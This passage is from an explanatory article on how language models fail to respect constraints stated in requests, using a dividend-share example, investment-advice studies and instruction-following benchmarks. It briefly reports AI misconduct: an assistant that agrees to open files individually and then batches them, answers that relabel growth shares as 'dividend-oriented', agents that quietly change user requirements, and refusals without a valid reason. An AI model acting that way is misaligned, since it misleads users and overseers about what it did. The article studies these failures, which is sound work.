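# When Language Models Fail to Respect a Stated Constraint

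## What counts as failing to respect a stated constraint

A constraint is a condition stated in a request that an acceptable answer must meet, such as a length, a tone, a budget, or something to leave out. A language model fails to respect a constraint when its answer does not meet that condition.

A user might ask a model, "Pick five US shares, dividend-oriented rather than growth-oriented, none from energy companies." Dividend-oriented shares come from companies that regularly pay part of their earnings to shareholders. Growth companies mostly reinvest their gains, so their investors count on a rising share price, according to *Stocks*, a guide from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms.

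### The constraints in the request

That sentence holds several constraints. Some are requirements, which are things the answer must contain or do. Here, it must name five shares, all of them American and dividend-oriented. "None from energy companies" is a prohibition, which is something the answer must not contain or do, and "rather than growth-oriented" works as one too. One oil company anywhere in the answer breaks the prohibition, however good the other four choices are, whereas a single sentence can satisfy a requirement such as "mention the dividend yield". *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs the two kinds in its test constraints for marketing and product texts, with one constraint to use the given keywords and another to avoid them.

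Constraints also differ in how they can be checked. A fixed rule in code can count the shares, so "five" is a program-checkable constraint. Whether a company is dividend-oriented depends on meaning and on facts outside the answer, so "dividend-oriented" is a semantic constraint. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), a paper on training models to follow instructions, calls roughly these two kinds "hard" and "soft" constraints. It checks the soft ones with a judge model, which is a language model that decides whether another model's answer meets a constraint.

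Whether a program can check a constraint depends partly on the data available. Given a table of US companies by sector, a program could check the energy prohibition, though it would be relying on the table's classification of energy companies. A check written in code can also be unsound. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a financial report whose Highlights section must mention "YoY" (year on year). A checker that searches the whole report for the term will pass a report that uses it elsewhere and has no Highlights section.

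### How the request reaches the model

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time, each depending on the tokens before it. The prompt is the text the model receives. Besides the user's request, it often includes a system prompt, which contains instructions that the company running the service places before the user's messages. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. In a long conversation, earlier questions and answers fill much of the window, and the original constraint is one short sentence among them. An agent is a model that a program runs repeatedly with access to tools such as web search, so that it can look up dividend records, for example, before it answers.

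A model's first training, on large amounts of text, mainly teaches it to predict plausible continuations. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) points out that this alone does not guarantee that the model will do what a user asks. Instruction tuning, a later stage, trains it further on requests paired with good answers. Whatever its training, a model has a default tilt toward certain answers when the constraint is absent. If a model asked only for five US shares mostly lists fast-growing technology companies, then a dividend constraint would require an answer it would not otherwise have produced.

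### The wrong answers, sorted

A violation is an answer that does not meet a stated constraint, whatever the cause. The most extreme kind is a reversal, in which the answer gives what the user asked to avoid, such as a list of five growth shares for a user who asked for no growth shares.

In an omission, the answer reads as if one clause of the request were missing. For example, it lists four companies with long dividend records and an oil producer, which the user asked to avoid. Including something the user ruled out also makes the answer partly a reversal, but it counts as one only if the answer as a whole goes against the request. The same reversal can have different causes. A model that favours growth shares by default and ignores the words "dividend-oriented" will list five growth shares, as would a model that inverted the instruction. "Reversal" therefore describes the answer, whatever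 its cause.

An answer partially complies when, for example, three of the five companies pay dividends and two do not. How severe the failure appears depends on the measure. A per-constraint rate is the share of individual constraints that answers meet, so an answer gets credit for each one it satisfies. An all-constraints rate is the share of answers that meet every constraint in the request, so partial compliance earns no credit. Some researchers also grade compliance within a single constraint. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) has judges mark each condition of a research brief as satisfied, stretched or violated. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) scores a 48-word text at about 0.96 out of 1 when the target was 50 words, but still records a fail.

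Relabelling is harder for the user to notice. The answer might list a company that has never paid a dividend under the heading "Reliable income", or end with a checklist that describes a list of growth shares as "dividend-oriented". A user who asked because they did not know the companies will probably believe the label, and so may a judge model that sees only the answer.

In later loss, the model's first list respects the constraint, but when the user asks it to replace the two weakest companies, it suggests growth shares. A test that stops after one answer cannot detect this. It can also be hard to tell whether the model has violated the constraint. If the user had asked for "anything with more upside?", they may have meant to loosen it. Kruthof concedes the same difficulty for experiments in which the user keeps asking for a more novel proposal, since part of any change may be the model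 adapting to the latest message.

### Failures of other kinds

A factual error is different from a failure to respect a constraint. Purpura and colleagues distinguish accuracy from compliance and note that a model can achieve either without the other. If a user asks for five dividend-paying companies, a list of five growth companies violates the request even if every figure is correct. A list of five sound dividend payers complies, even if it puts one company's headquarters in the wrong city. Under a semantic constraint, however, a factual error can cause a violation. For example, a model may list a company that stopped its dividend last year because its training text is older than that.

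A model asked to recommend shares, but no energy companies, may refuse to recommend any. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a scheme for analysing agent failures, counts refusal without a valid reason as a failure to follow instructions. That is reasonable from the user's point of view, but a model that declines to give investment advice may have had no difficulty with the constraint. Refusals also distort scores, because they fail requirements but satisfy prohibitions. For example, an empty list contains no energy companies. It is therefore better to count refusals separately.

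The dividend request is also ambiguous. *Stocks*, a page on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's site for investors, describes income stocks as those that pay dividends consistently, while FINRA reserves the term for stocks with a higher-than-average dividend. A company that consistently pays a small dividend fits the first description but not the second. An electricity supplier raises a similar problem. The Commission's page gives an established utility as its typical income stock, and FINRA names utilities as an example of a sector, but many people would call a power company an energy company. If a constraint has two reasonable readings, an answer that meets one of them does not violate it. The fault, if there is one, is choosing a reading without asking or saying so. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) lists that fault separately from failure to follow task constraints, and adds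 that people frequently misdiagnose it as incorrect reasoning.

Some requests are impossible to satisfy, such as one for "five dividend-oriented shares from companies that have never paid a dividend". *SEIF* (2026), which trains models on instructions of growing difficulty, sets a strict test: constraints conflict only if they provably exclude one another. A hard request does not qualify if some possible output would satisfy all of it. Any answer to an impossible request breaks a constraint, so what matters is how the model handles the conflict. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three responses: asking the user which constraint to keep, choosing one and saying so, and answering without mentioning the conflict. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes agents that explain the conflict and offer a feasible alternative from agents that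 quietly change what the user required. Vasileva deliberately writes impossible requests, such as avoiding the letter "e" while including the word "telephone", to find out which constraint the model breaks.

A reply sometimes breaks a constraint openly, as in "You asked for no energy companies, but this pipeline operator's dividend is hard to ignore." This is still a violation, though the user can at least object. A reply that accepts the rule and then breaks it is more troubling. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) describes an auditor who tells an assistant to open each file individually. The assistant agrees, then summarises all fifty in a single batch. Because the auditor's constraint concerns method, the evidence is in the log of the assistant's actions, and the summary might look the same either way. The agreement doesn't establish that the assistant broke the rule knowingly, because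 a model is likely to produce "Yes, I will" after an order whether or not anything it does afterwards depends on it.

### Misunderstanding a constraint and failing to apply it

Suppose the list includes a software company that has never paid a dividend. The model may have associated "dividend-oriented" with something else, such as "large and reputable". It may have understood the term but been wrong about the company. Or it may have had both right and still favored the companies it picks by default as it wrote out the names. The list is the same in every case, so a reader can't identify the cause from the list alone.

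Testing whether a model understood a constraint requires a working definition of "understood". One possible definition is that a model has misunderstood a constraint if it treats it in the same wrong way across different tests. If the model's answer violates the constraint but other tests show that it interprets the constraint correctly, it has failed to apply it. Both judgments require evidence beyond the answer itself.

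The simplest extra test is to ask the model what the constraints were. Kruthof does this in a copy of the conversation, so that the question and reply never enter the original. If the model restates the constraint correctly, it probably had not lost access to it. But the model can copy the constraint from its context window, and Kruthof cautions that the test shows what the model can reproduce on demand, rather than how much the constraint influenced its writing. The test shows even less about whether the model understands the constraint, since a model can copy "dividend-oriented" without being able to identify which companies qualify.

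*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tests meaning more directly. It measures how often a model misapplies a concept that it has defined correctly. For the share list, one could ask the model in a fresh conversation whether each company is a dividend share. If it said no about a company it had listed, that would suggest a failure to apply the constraint. If it said yes, it could have either misread the constraint or had a wrong fact about the company, and asking about the company's dividend record could help to show which.

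Farajidizaji and Raina tackle a different confusion, between not following an instruction and not being able to do the task. They put the same question to a model under an ordinary instruction and under one that cuts against it: choose an incorrect option, report the opposite sentiment, return twice the answer. Their failure rate is

*items answered correctly under both instructions ÷ items answered correctly under the ordinary instruction*

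where "correctly" always refers to the ordinary answer, so that a correct answer under the second instruction is a failure to follow it. Dividing in this way removes the items that the model could not solve in the first place. It does not show whether the model misread "choose an incorrect option" or read it properly and gave the usual answer regardless.

Some models write out reasoning before their final answer. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, uses the term "execution gap" for cases where the reasoning addresses a rule but the answer breaks it. Such a gap suggests that the model didn't simply overlook the rule. But the model may still have misread it, because Senthil Kumar scores only how relevant the reasoning is to the rule, not whether it interprets the rule correctly.

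Vasileva treats partial compliance as a sign that the model understood the constraint but could not keep to it. This is persuasive when the model gets 48 words out of 50, but less so when it picks three dividend payers out of five, because a model that ignored the constraint altogether would include some dividend payers by chance.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Much of the research uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test requests with a set way of scoring the answers. Researchers can use a benchmark to measure how often models violate constraints in its requests, but they usually learn much less from it about why. Experiments that change one thing at a time are better for finding the causes, but they generally cover a narrower range of requests.

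| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with investment advice | Does a stated investment preference change what the model recommends, compared with its default tilt? | Whether the same holds for other subjects |
| Benchmarks scored by a program | How often do models meet constraints that code can check, singly and together? | Semantic constraints such as "dividend-oriented" |
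| Benchmarks scored by a judge model or a person | How often do models meet constraints that depend on meaning? | How far the judge's own errors shape the figure |
| Experiments on prohibitions | Do models handle "do not" differently from "do"? | Whether a difference comes from the wording or from the difficulty of the task |
| Experiments on long conversations and long tasks | Does a constraint that the model met at first still hold many steps later? | Whether the later messages changed the request |
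| Reports from systems in use | Do such violations happen outside tests, and what do they cost? | How common they are, since few people report the answers that went right |
| Studies of training | Does a change in training change how often models meet constraints? | The cause of any single wrong answer |

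## Experiments with investment advice

### A score for the dividend request

Suppose a model answers the dividend request with five companies and tells the user to put a fifth of the money into each. A share's dividend yield is one year's dividend divided by the share price. If the five yields are 0.0, 0.4, 0.7, 2.8 and 3.1%, the yield of the whole portfolio is their average:

*(0.0 + 0.4 + 0.7 + 2.8 + 3.1) ÷ 5 = 1.4%*

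A tester who requires a dividend yield of at least 3% will record a violation, even if every line of the reply contains the word "dividend". Setting a minimum lets a program check a semantic constraint, but the tester chose that minimum and the user never mentioned it. The same list passes if the minimum is 1%. If the rule is that every company must pay a dividend, the list fails because one company doesn't. Testers should therefore set the rule before looking at any answers, and ideally report how the result changes under other reasonable rules.

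The choice of companies is a bigger problem with this list than the equal split. To reach 3% with these five, the user would have to put at least two-thirds of the money into the company that yields 3.1%.

The score also needs a comparison with the portfolio the same model produces without the dividend clause. If that portfolio yields 0.5%, the clause nearly tripled the yield, to 1.4%, but the model still missed the 3% floor. If it already yields 1.4%, the clause did not change the yield. Many experiments with investment advice measure only whether the portfolio moves in the requested direction, or only whether it stays within a set limit.

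In the experiments closest to this test, the stated constraint is a level of risk, low fees or limited sensitivity to the market, rather than dividends. None shows a model answering a request for dividends with growth shares, so that case remains hypothetical.

### What models recommend by default

Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected share recommendations from several models every day. The portfolios leaned towards large companies, shares with momentum (those whose prices had recently risen strongly) and companies with a low book-to-market ratio, which is a company's net assets in its accounts divided by its stock market value. A low ratio means investors value a company at far more than its net assets, usually because they expect its profits to grow, so researchers use it to identify growth companies.

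According to a summary on the site Altiorem, the companies that the models recommended in the paper *AI managed household portfolios* had an average book-to-market ratio of 0.24, against 0.71 for the full sample. Semiconductor companies made up an average of 40.9% of the portfolios. The models were ChatGPT 5.0 and 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026) adds that one version of ChatGPT kept 18 to 20% of the money in the chip designer Nvidia.

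This is a default tilt towards the companies that the user in the dividend example wants to avoid. The match isn't exact, because a company with a low book-to-market ratio can also pay a good dividend.

Carlin and colleagues attribute the choices mainly to media attention. The recommended companies had nearly ten times as many news articles about them as the average company. If that explanation is right, a company with a long dividend record but little news coverage is less likely to be recommended. The evidence is a correlation, though, and a model may also recommend large companies for other reasons, such as their weight in the main share indexes.

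The wording of the request probably contributes to the tilt too. One set of prompts called for a portfolio that would beat a market index over one year, which could reasonably be taken as a request for risk. Broader questions seem to bring different advice. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, found that GPT-5.2's recommendations would move people towards diversified share funds and larger savings buffers, with less money in shares as they get older.

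Users can also add to the tilt. Swedroe's *AI Meets DIY* describes a study by Moss, Wegner and Zechman of 3,141 real conversations with an AI investment adviser in 2024. The more investors wrote, the riskier and less diversified their portfolios became, partly because the investors steered the adviser towards shares that had recently done well. A growth-heavy portfolio from a real conversation may therefore be what the user asked for.

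Carlin and colleagues also tested a numerical constraint. On 2 January 2026 they added a prompt that asked for a market beta between 0.9 and 1.1. Beta measures how strongly a portfolio tends to move with the market. When the market falls 1%, a portfolio with a beta of 1.6 tends to fall about 1.6%. The average beta was 1.6 without the constraint. *AI managed household portfolios* reports that the models persistently recommended portfolios at the higher end of the range when the constraint was added.

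The constraint therefore had a large effect, and the typical portfolio seems to have met it. The summary doesn't say how many portfolios fell outside the range, so a violation rate can't be calculated from it. A portfolio with a beta of 1.09 complies fully, but staying near the top of the range suggests that the default still influences which of the permitted portfolios the model picks. A portfolio that passes at 1.09 could also fail if its beta were estimated from a different period of past prices.

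### Stated risk preferences

Several studies have found that models adjust their advice when a user states how much risk they want. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) tested this with three models from that year, GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model advised the same 1,000 invented investors five times, each time choosing a portfolio with 30, 60 or 90% in shares and the rest in bonds. The prompt did not label the portfolios "conservative" or "aggressive", so a model could not simply match a word in the investor's profile to a label.

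The investor's stated risk tolerance and time horizon influenced the models' recommendations most. Risk tolerance separated the recommendations so cleanly that the researchers avoided one standard significance test, which becomes unreliable in such cases. But different models recommended portfolios with different levels of risk to identical clients.

In *Stock portfolio selection based on risk appetite*, Schneider and Yilmaz (2025) gave ChatGPT models a harder task than choosing from three ready-made portfolios: building portfolios of US and European shares. They also found that the models adjusted the risk to the user's stated appetite.

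Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, in *Biased echoes*, got a similar result with older versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. Their prompts described a person aged 15, 30 or 50 with $10,000 to invest and varied how much risk the person would accept. One measure was the share of the portfolio in the three companies that investors had traded most in the previous three months. This share was as low as 0.67% for cautious investors, compared with 38.18% for those willing to take a lot of risk.

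These results are evidence against the idea that models generally ignore what investors say they want. A model that gives cautious users fewer shares than adventurous ones has responded to their preferences. But "not too many risks" sets no specific limit, so the results don't show whether models would respect one, such as a minimum dividend.

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked how much the rest of a client's profile matters once the model knows the client's risk tolerance. They generated 1,000 synthetic clients, sampling age, income, savings, debt, dependents and other characteristics so that they were almost uncorrelated. This let them separate the influence of income, say, from that of age. GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 then divided each client's money among 20 investment products.

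For each class of investment, Ross and Lo fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the language model's allocation from the client's characteristics. They worked out how much each characteristic contributed to the prediction and scaled these contributions, s₁ to sₖ, to add up to 1. Their measure of feature concentration is the sum of the squares:

*FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²*

FC is 0.1 if ten characteristics matter equally and 1 if only one matters. For GPT-4o's allocation to shares, it was 0.780. Risk tolerance accounted for 0.778 of this, since it contributed 88.2% of the predictive weight. FC means little if the simpler model predicts badly, but here that model explained about 88% of the variation in the allocations.

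Ross and Lo report that stated risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88% of the predictive weight in most models. Their appendix gives slightly lower figures for the allocation to shares in two of the newer models, 53.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 55.3% for GPT-5.4. Requiring the models to search the web did not consistently make the weight less concentrated. In GPT-4o, search cut the concentration by 65% for cash and savings but raised it by 16% for shares.

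Ross and Lo call this pattern "heuristic collapse" because suitable advice should also reflect whether a client can afford to lose money. They note that Fieberg and colleagues found the same reliance on risk tolerance across 32 models but consider it broadly appropriate. The measure cannot settle this disagreement because a high concentration is sometimes sensible. For example, GPT-4o's allocation to tax-advantaged accounts depended mostly on whether the client had an education goal, which is reasonable because the menu included a college savings plan.

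A characteristic can also have a consistent but small effect. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* found that all three models it tested gave older investors more cautious portfolios, which is compatible with age mattering much less than risk tolerance.

This experiment tests whether the model uses a client's stated circumstances, not whether it obeys a command. A client who reports a low income hasn't told the model to do anything, so an allocation that barely reflects income violates no stated constraint. Risk tolerance, the most explicit preference in the profile, had the greatest influence. By analogy, "dividend-oriented" might have more effect than "I am retired and live off my savings", though Ross and Lo didn't test either. Their menu listed dividend growth shares and growth shares separately, but they report the results by broad class, which hides any shift between the two.

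### Fees and numerical limits

Winder and colleagues ran one of the few investment experiments with a stated prohibition. They added "I don't want to pay any management fees" to their usual ChatGPT prompt and compared the resulting portfolios with those from the original prompt. The average cost of the funds in the portfolios fell only slightly, and the drop was not statistically significant. The average also stayed above the cost of the benchmark, a fund that tracks shares worldwide.

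Winder and colleagues report that over 48% of the money still went into actively managed funds or single shares. This looks like a weak response, although the measurement doesn't quite match the instruction. Single shares carry no management fee, so they are compatible with the prohibition, but the benchmark fund costs 0.07% a year and would violate it on a strict reading. A direct test would count the portfolios that contain any fund with a fee.

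A broader instruction had more effect. Telling ChatGPT to avoid common mistakes "such as lack of diversification, cluster risks, and active management" reduced the share of actively managed investments by over 32%. The instruction listed several problems at once and mentioned active management itself rather than fees, so the experiment can't show which part of the wording made the difference.

In another variation, the user wanted to invest in a socially responsible way. ChatGPT moved money into utilities, largely because of green energy. The portfolios' average rating for environmental, social and governance performance did not rise significantly, although very low ratings became less common. The new portfolios fit the topic of the request without clearly improving the ratings. A model could fail a dividend request in the same way if it chose companies from industries known for dividends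 without checking what those companies pay.

Winder and colleagues first tested ChatGPT 3.5, which is now several generations old. They later checked GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and again found portfolios concentrated in a few sectors, but that check used the basic prompt without the fee sentence, so it does not show whether newer models handle the prohibition better.

Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *BiasMix-Finance*, used constraints that a program can check exactly. Each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 nano and Llama 3.3 70B, had to divide an investor's money among 16 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like shares. The investor was conservative, moderate or aggressive, and each profile came with five caps:

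| Cap on the portfolio | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility (typical yearly swing in value) | 6% | 10% | 14% |
| Average yearly fee | 0.20% | 0.30% | 0.40% |
| Concentration (sum of squared weights) | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Largest single fund | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| Largest single sector | 30% | 40% | 50% |

The scenario also included a text pushing the model towards a particular choice, such as "Strongly prefer VGT" (a technology fund). Kukreja and colleagues present these texts as biases, but a model may well treat them as instructions. In one draft, the model explained its holding in gold with the words "as requested". Some violations may therefore occur because the model follows one part of the prompt at the expense of another.

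The models used three methods: answering directly, criticising and revising a draft before answering, and producing five candidates from which the program selected the one with the smallest violation. Depending on the model and method, 47.6 to 85.7% of the first drafts broke at least one cap, and the rate over all combinations was 67.2%. Gemini had both the highest and the lowest rate, breaking a cap in 18 of 21 scenarios when it answered directly and in 10 of 21 when the program chose among five candidates.

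These percentages are imprecise because each combination had only 21 test scenarios. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's best result, for example, runs from 28% to 68%. The models are also small or inexpensive, so the rates don't indicate how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

The conservative profile strongly affects the totals, because every first draft for a conservative investor failed, whichever model and method produced it. Kukreja and colleagues made this profile very strict. Its concentration cap of 0.12 requires at least nine funds, because eight equal holdings already give a concentration of 0.125. Bonds are the obvious choice for a cautious investor, but only three of the 16 funds hold them, and under the cap those three can make up at most about 56% of the portfolio. The rest, at least about 44%, has to go into shares and gold, yet the portfolio's volatility must not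 exceed 6%.

Few portfolios satisfy all of this, and a model that recommended mostly bonds would fail even though many people would call that advice conservative. Seven of the 21 test scenarios used this profile, so they alone added at least 33 percentage points to every reported rate. Without them, the overall rate would be about 51%. For aggressive investors, whose caps are looser, violations fell from 47.6% with direct answers to 4.8% when the program chose among five candidates. The difficulty of the caps explains much of the headline figure.

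Whether the failures count as disobedience depends on what the prompt contained. Kukreja and colleagues describe each scenario as providing a risk profile with caps, which suggests that the model was given the numbers. The appendix quotes two of the biasing texts and sets out the required answer format, but these don't show how the prompt worded the caps, or whether it included the volatilities and correlations needed to calculate a portfolio's risk. Without those data, a model could only guess whether its portfolio met the volatility cap.

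The sample drafts are inconsistent in respecting the cap on a single fund. One draft for an aggressive investor puts 45% into the technology fund, which is exactly the cap. One for a conservative investor puts 100% into a single bond fund, although the cap is 25%. If that cap was in the prompt, this draft clearly violates it, and no market data are needed to check this.

Kukreja and colleagues then repaired the drafts with a program that searches for the portfolio that meets every cap and differs least from the draft, measured by the squared changes in the weights, with a small penalty for volatility. In the tests, this removed every violation. The median correction was 0.066, roughly equal to moving 5% of the money from one fund to another. Conservative drafts needed much larger changes. The program had to cut the all-bond draft's only holding by at least three-quarters.

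The guarantee comes from the program and covers only constraints expressed as numbers. A minimum dividend yield would be easy to add, but if the program could only reweight the five companies in the earlier example, with each capped at 25%, the highest possible yield would be 1.75%. To reach 3%, the program would have to replace some of the companies, and it would then be making much of the recommendation itself. It also could not determine whether a 3% minimum reflects what the user meant by "dividend-oriented".

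### Preferences that emerge in conversation

In the experiments above, the researchers wrote the preference into the prompt. Many users don't know how to state their preferences, so an adviser has to ask questions to learn them. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, with Llama-3.1 8B, a small model, as the adviser. They recruited 64 people and analysed the results of 60.

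Each participant played an investor described in a short narrative. The three profiles were a conservative investor who wanted stable returns and regular dividends, an investor interested in fast-growing healthcare companies, and a risk-taker looking for undervalued companies. The conservative profile makes this the study closest to the dividend request. Each profile contained three preferences. The adviser asked questions, and a model then summarised the answers as a list of preferences. Elicitation accuracy is the share of the investor's preferences that this list captured correctly, which would be 0.50 by chance.

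| Investor profile | Human expert | Model, average of its versions |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-oriented | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Conservative, seeking income | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Risk-taking, seeking undervalued companies | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| All profiles | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The model did fairly well with the income investor, scoring 0.82 to the human expert's 0.89. The expert interviewed only three people per profile, so 0.89 means eight preferences out of nine, and the difference between the two scores is smaller than one preference. The model failed much more clearly with the risk-taking investor, where its score was close to chance.

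Takayanagi and colleagues examined the failures and found that the surrounding context could override what an investor had said, so that the summary contained a preference the investor had not expressed. This was more likely when participants were unsure or contradicted themselves, for example by choosing non-cyclical shares but also expressing interest in consumer discretionary companies. Those companies sell things people can do without, so their business rises and falls with the economy. The researchers do not report how often the context overrode an investor's statement, or a case in which the model turned a wish for dividends into a wish for growth.

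Other errors began with the participants. Some confused growth shares with value shares, which look cheap relative to the company's accounts or earnings, and so gave the adviser the wrong preference. If a user asks for growth but means value, a model that records "growth" has respected the stated constraint, even though its advice will be unsuitable. A good human adviser might notice the confusion, but missing it is not the same failure as overriding a clear statement.

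In the second stage, participants discussed four companies with the adviser and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest in each. Takayanagi and colleagues compared each ranking with one based on a financial expert's scores, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and -1 for the reverse order. The average correlation was 0.110 when the adviser did not know the investor's preferences and 0.310 when it had the list from the first stage.

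The correlation was 0.481 when the list had captured more than half of the preferences, but -0.228 when it had captured half or fewer, which means that participants in the second case tended to favour the less suitable companies. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that an adviser that misidentifies people's preferences directs them towards the wrong investments.

That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the adviser's influence. The correlations measure the participants' rankings, not the model's recommendations, and participants were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Someone who misunderstood the difference between growth and value could have given poor answers in the first stage and then ranked the companies poorly in the second, whatever the adviser said. The three averages also imply that the group with failed elicitation was small, with only about seven of the 29 people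 in this part of the study.

Participants were poor judges of whether the adviser had taken their preferences into account. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the statement that the adviser understood their needs at 5.76 for the version without their preferences and 5.72 for the version with them. They rated the version with their preferences higher by a statistically reliable margin on only one of the seven questions, which asked whether the adviser provided the necessary financial knowledge.

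Another group compared two advisers that both had the preferences but differed in personality. Participants' rankings correlated less with the expert's after they talked to the extroverted adviser (0.122) than after they talked to the conscientious one (0.26). They still said they would be more willing to use the extroverted one. Its language was more positive, and it tended to overlook serious drawbacks of the companies it discussed.

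## Benchmarks scored by a program

Kukreja and colleagues could check each portfolio exactly, but they had only 21 test scenarios for each combination of model and method. Benchmarks for constrained writing can be much larger, because code can generate the requests as well as check the answers. Vasileva's Constraint Saturation Evaluation, published in August 2026, is based on 369,753 automatic checks. However, these benchmarks can only use constraints that code can check, so a term like "dividend-oriented" would have to be replaced with a number.

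### How such a test is built

A tester takes an ordinary writing task, adds constraints from a fixed list and sends the combined request to a model. Each constraint has a checker, a short piece of code that returns pass or fail. To check "exactly three paragraphs", for example, the code splits the text at blank lines and counts the pieces. The score summarises the results over all requests.

One of Vasileva's example requests is for a short essay about renewable energy. The essay must avoid the letter "e", have three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, use no words longer than eight letters, and include "solar", "carbon" and "wind". The checkers don't measure the essay's quality, so a nonsensical one could pass.

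Zhou and colleagues established this kind of test in 2023 with IFEval. It has 541 requests for poems, essays, blog posts and similar texts, and 25 types of constraint, such as a limit on the number of words in capital letters. Purpura and colleagues found that the requests average 37 words and 1.54 constraints.

IFEval has a strict and a loose score. Under strict scoring, the answer must pass exactly as the model wrote it. Under loose scoring, it can also pass after the program removes the first line, the last line or the symbols for bold and italic text. An answer that opens with the line "Sure, here is your essay" can therefore pass even when the request specified the first word. Loose scoring can also pass an answer with a real violation, such as a forbidden word that appears only in the last line.

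IFEval no longer separates the leading models well. According to Mao and Chen, these models score above 80%, and so do some models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards.

A high score may also reflect training on the same types of constraint. Developers have had IFEval's 25 types since 2023, and a program that scores answers can also supply rewards in training. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore built IFBench, a set of 300 requests with constraint types that IFEval lacks. Vasileva cites IFBench as evidence that models overfit to IFEval's types, meaning that their skill at those types carries over poorly to new ones.

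Mao and Chen suspect the same cause for one of their own results. Of the 35 constraint types in their benchmark, the hardest for seven recent models was the length of the text in characters, with a pass rate of 53.5%. IFEval has no checker for this type, so they suggest that models have probably had less training on it. But IFEval does include the next two hardest types, the number of words (67.3%) and the first word of a particular paragraph (73.2%), so less training can explain only part of the difficulty.

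### Two rates and the arithmetic between them

Suppose a model gives *m* answers, each to a request with *k* constraints. Let *sᵢⱼ* be 1 if answer *i* meets constraint *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The two rates are then

*per-constraint rate = (1 ÷ mk) × Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ*

*all-constraints rate = (1 ÷ m) × Σᵢ (sᵢ₁ × sᵢ₂ × … × sᵢₖ)*

In the second formula, a single 0 makes the whole product 0.

The same per-constraint rate can correspond to very different all-constraints rates. Suppose a model answers two requests with four constraints each. If one answer meets all four and the other meets two, the per-constraint rate is 75% and the all-constraints rate is 50%. If each answer meets three, the per-constraint rate is still 75%, but the all-constraints rate is zero.

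The relationship is simple if failures are independent, meaning that failing one constraint makes failing another neither more nor less likely. A model that meets each constraint with probability *p* then meets all *k* with probability *pᵏ*. At 90% per constraint, it meets eight constraints together only 43% of the time:

*0.9⁸ = 0.43*

If failures on different constraints are independent, a model must meet each of eight constraints 98.7% of the time to meet all eight in 90% of its answers. If they are not independent, a model that meets each constraint 90% of the time could meet all eight in anywhere from 20% of answers, if no answer fails more than one constraint, to 90%, if every failed answer fails all eight. IFEval prompts average only 1.54 constraints, so with independent failures the same model would meet every constraint in roughly 85% of answers. A good IFEval score is therefore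 weak evidence of how well a model handles requests with many constraints.

Researchers usually calculate the per-constraint rate by pooling the constraints from all requests, so a request with twelve constraints counts twelve times as much as a request with one. The all-constraints rate counts each request once, however many constraints it has.

### From one constraint to twelve

Vasileva tested how the performance of 15 models changes as constraints accumulate, using requests with one to twelve constraints from a list of 36 types. Some types concern the structure of the text, such as the number of sentences, and others its letters and words, its format, its numbers or the order of its sentences. A few involve reasoning, such as solving a logic puzzle and reporting the solution in a set format.

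A program drew the constraints at random, discarded combinations that it could identify as impossible, and shuffled the rest before writing them into the request. It chose the settings for each constraint, such as a target of 40 to 60 words, from the same range regardless of the number of constraints, so that longer requests would not also contain stricter ones. The program discarded about 32% of combinations with four constraints and 98% of those with twelve, so the longest requests come from an unusually compatible set.

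GPT-5.5 performed best by a wide margin, with an all-constraints rate of 64.2% and a per-constraint rate of 79.8%. Both figures cover requests of every length. The last column of the table gives the smallest number of constraints at which fewer than half of a model's answers met all of them.

| Model | All-constraints rate | Per-constraint rate | Per-constraint rate with one constraint | Per-constraint rate with eight | Threshold |
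|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.2% | 79.8% | 98.4% | 80.2% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.6% | 67.0% | 78.9% | 66.3% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.4% | 42.1% | 90.5% | 30.2% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.6% | 55.6% | 80.3% | 50.2% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 23.2% | 35.6% | 77.6% | 24.5% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.4% | 22.4% | 80.8% | 12.1% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12.4% | 46.4% | 62.4% | 43.0% | 2 |
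| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 15.5% | 48.4% | 14.7% | 1 |

Twelve of the 15 models had a threshold of three or less. Across all models, the pass rate was 70.7% with one constraint. With eight, models met 40.7% of individual constraints but satisfied the whole request only 5.7% of the time. With twelve, these rates fell to 29.2% and 1.4%.

Vasileva fitted a simple formula to the average per-constraint rate:

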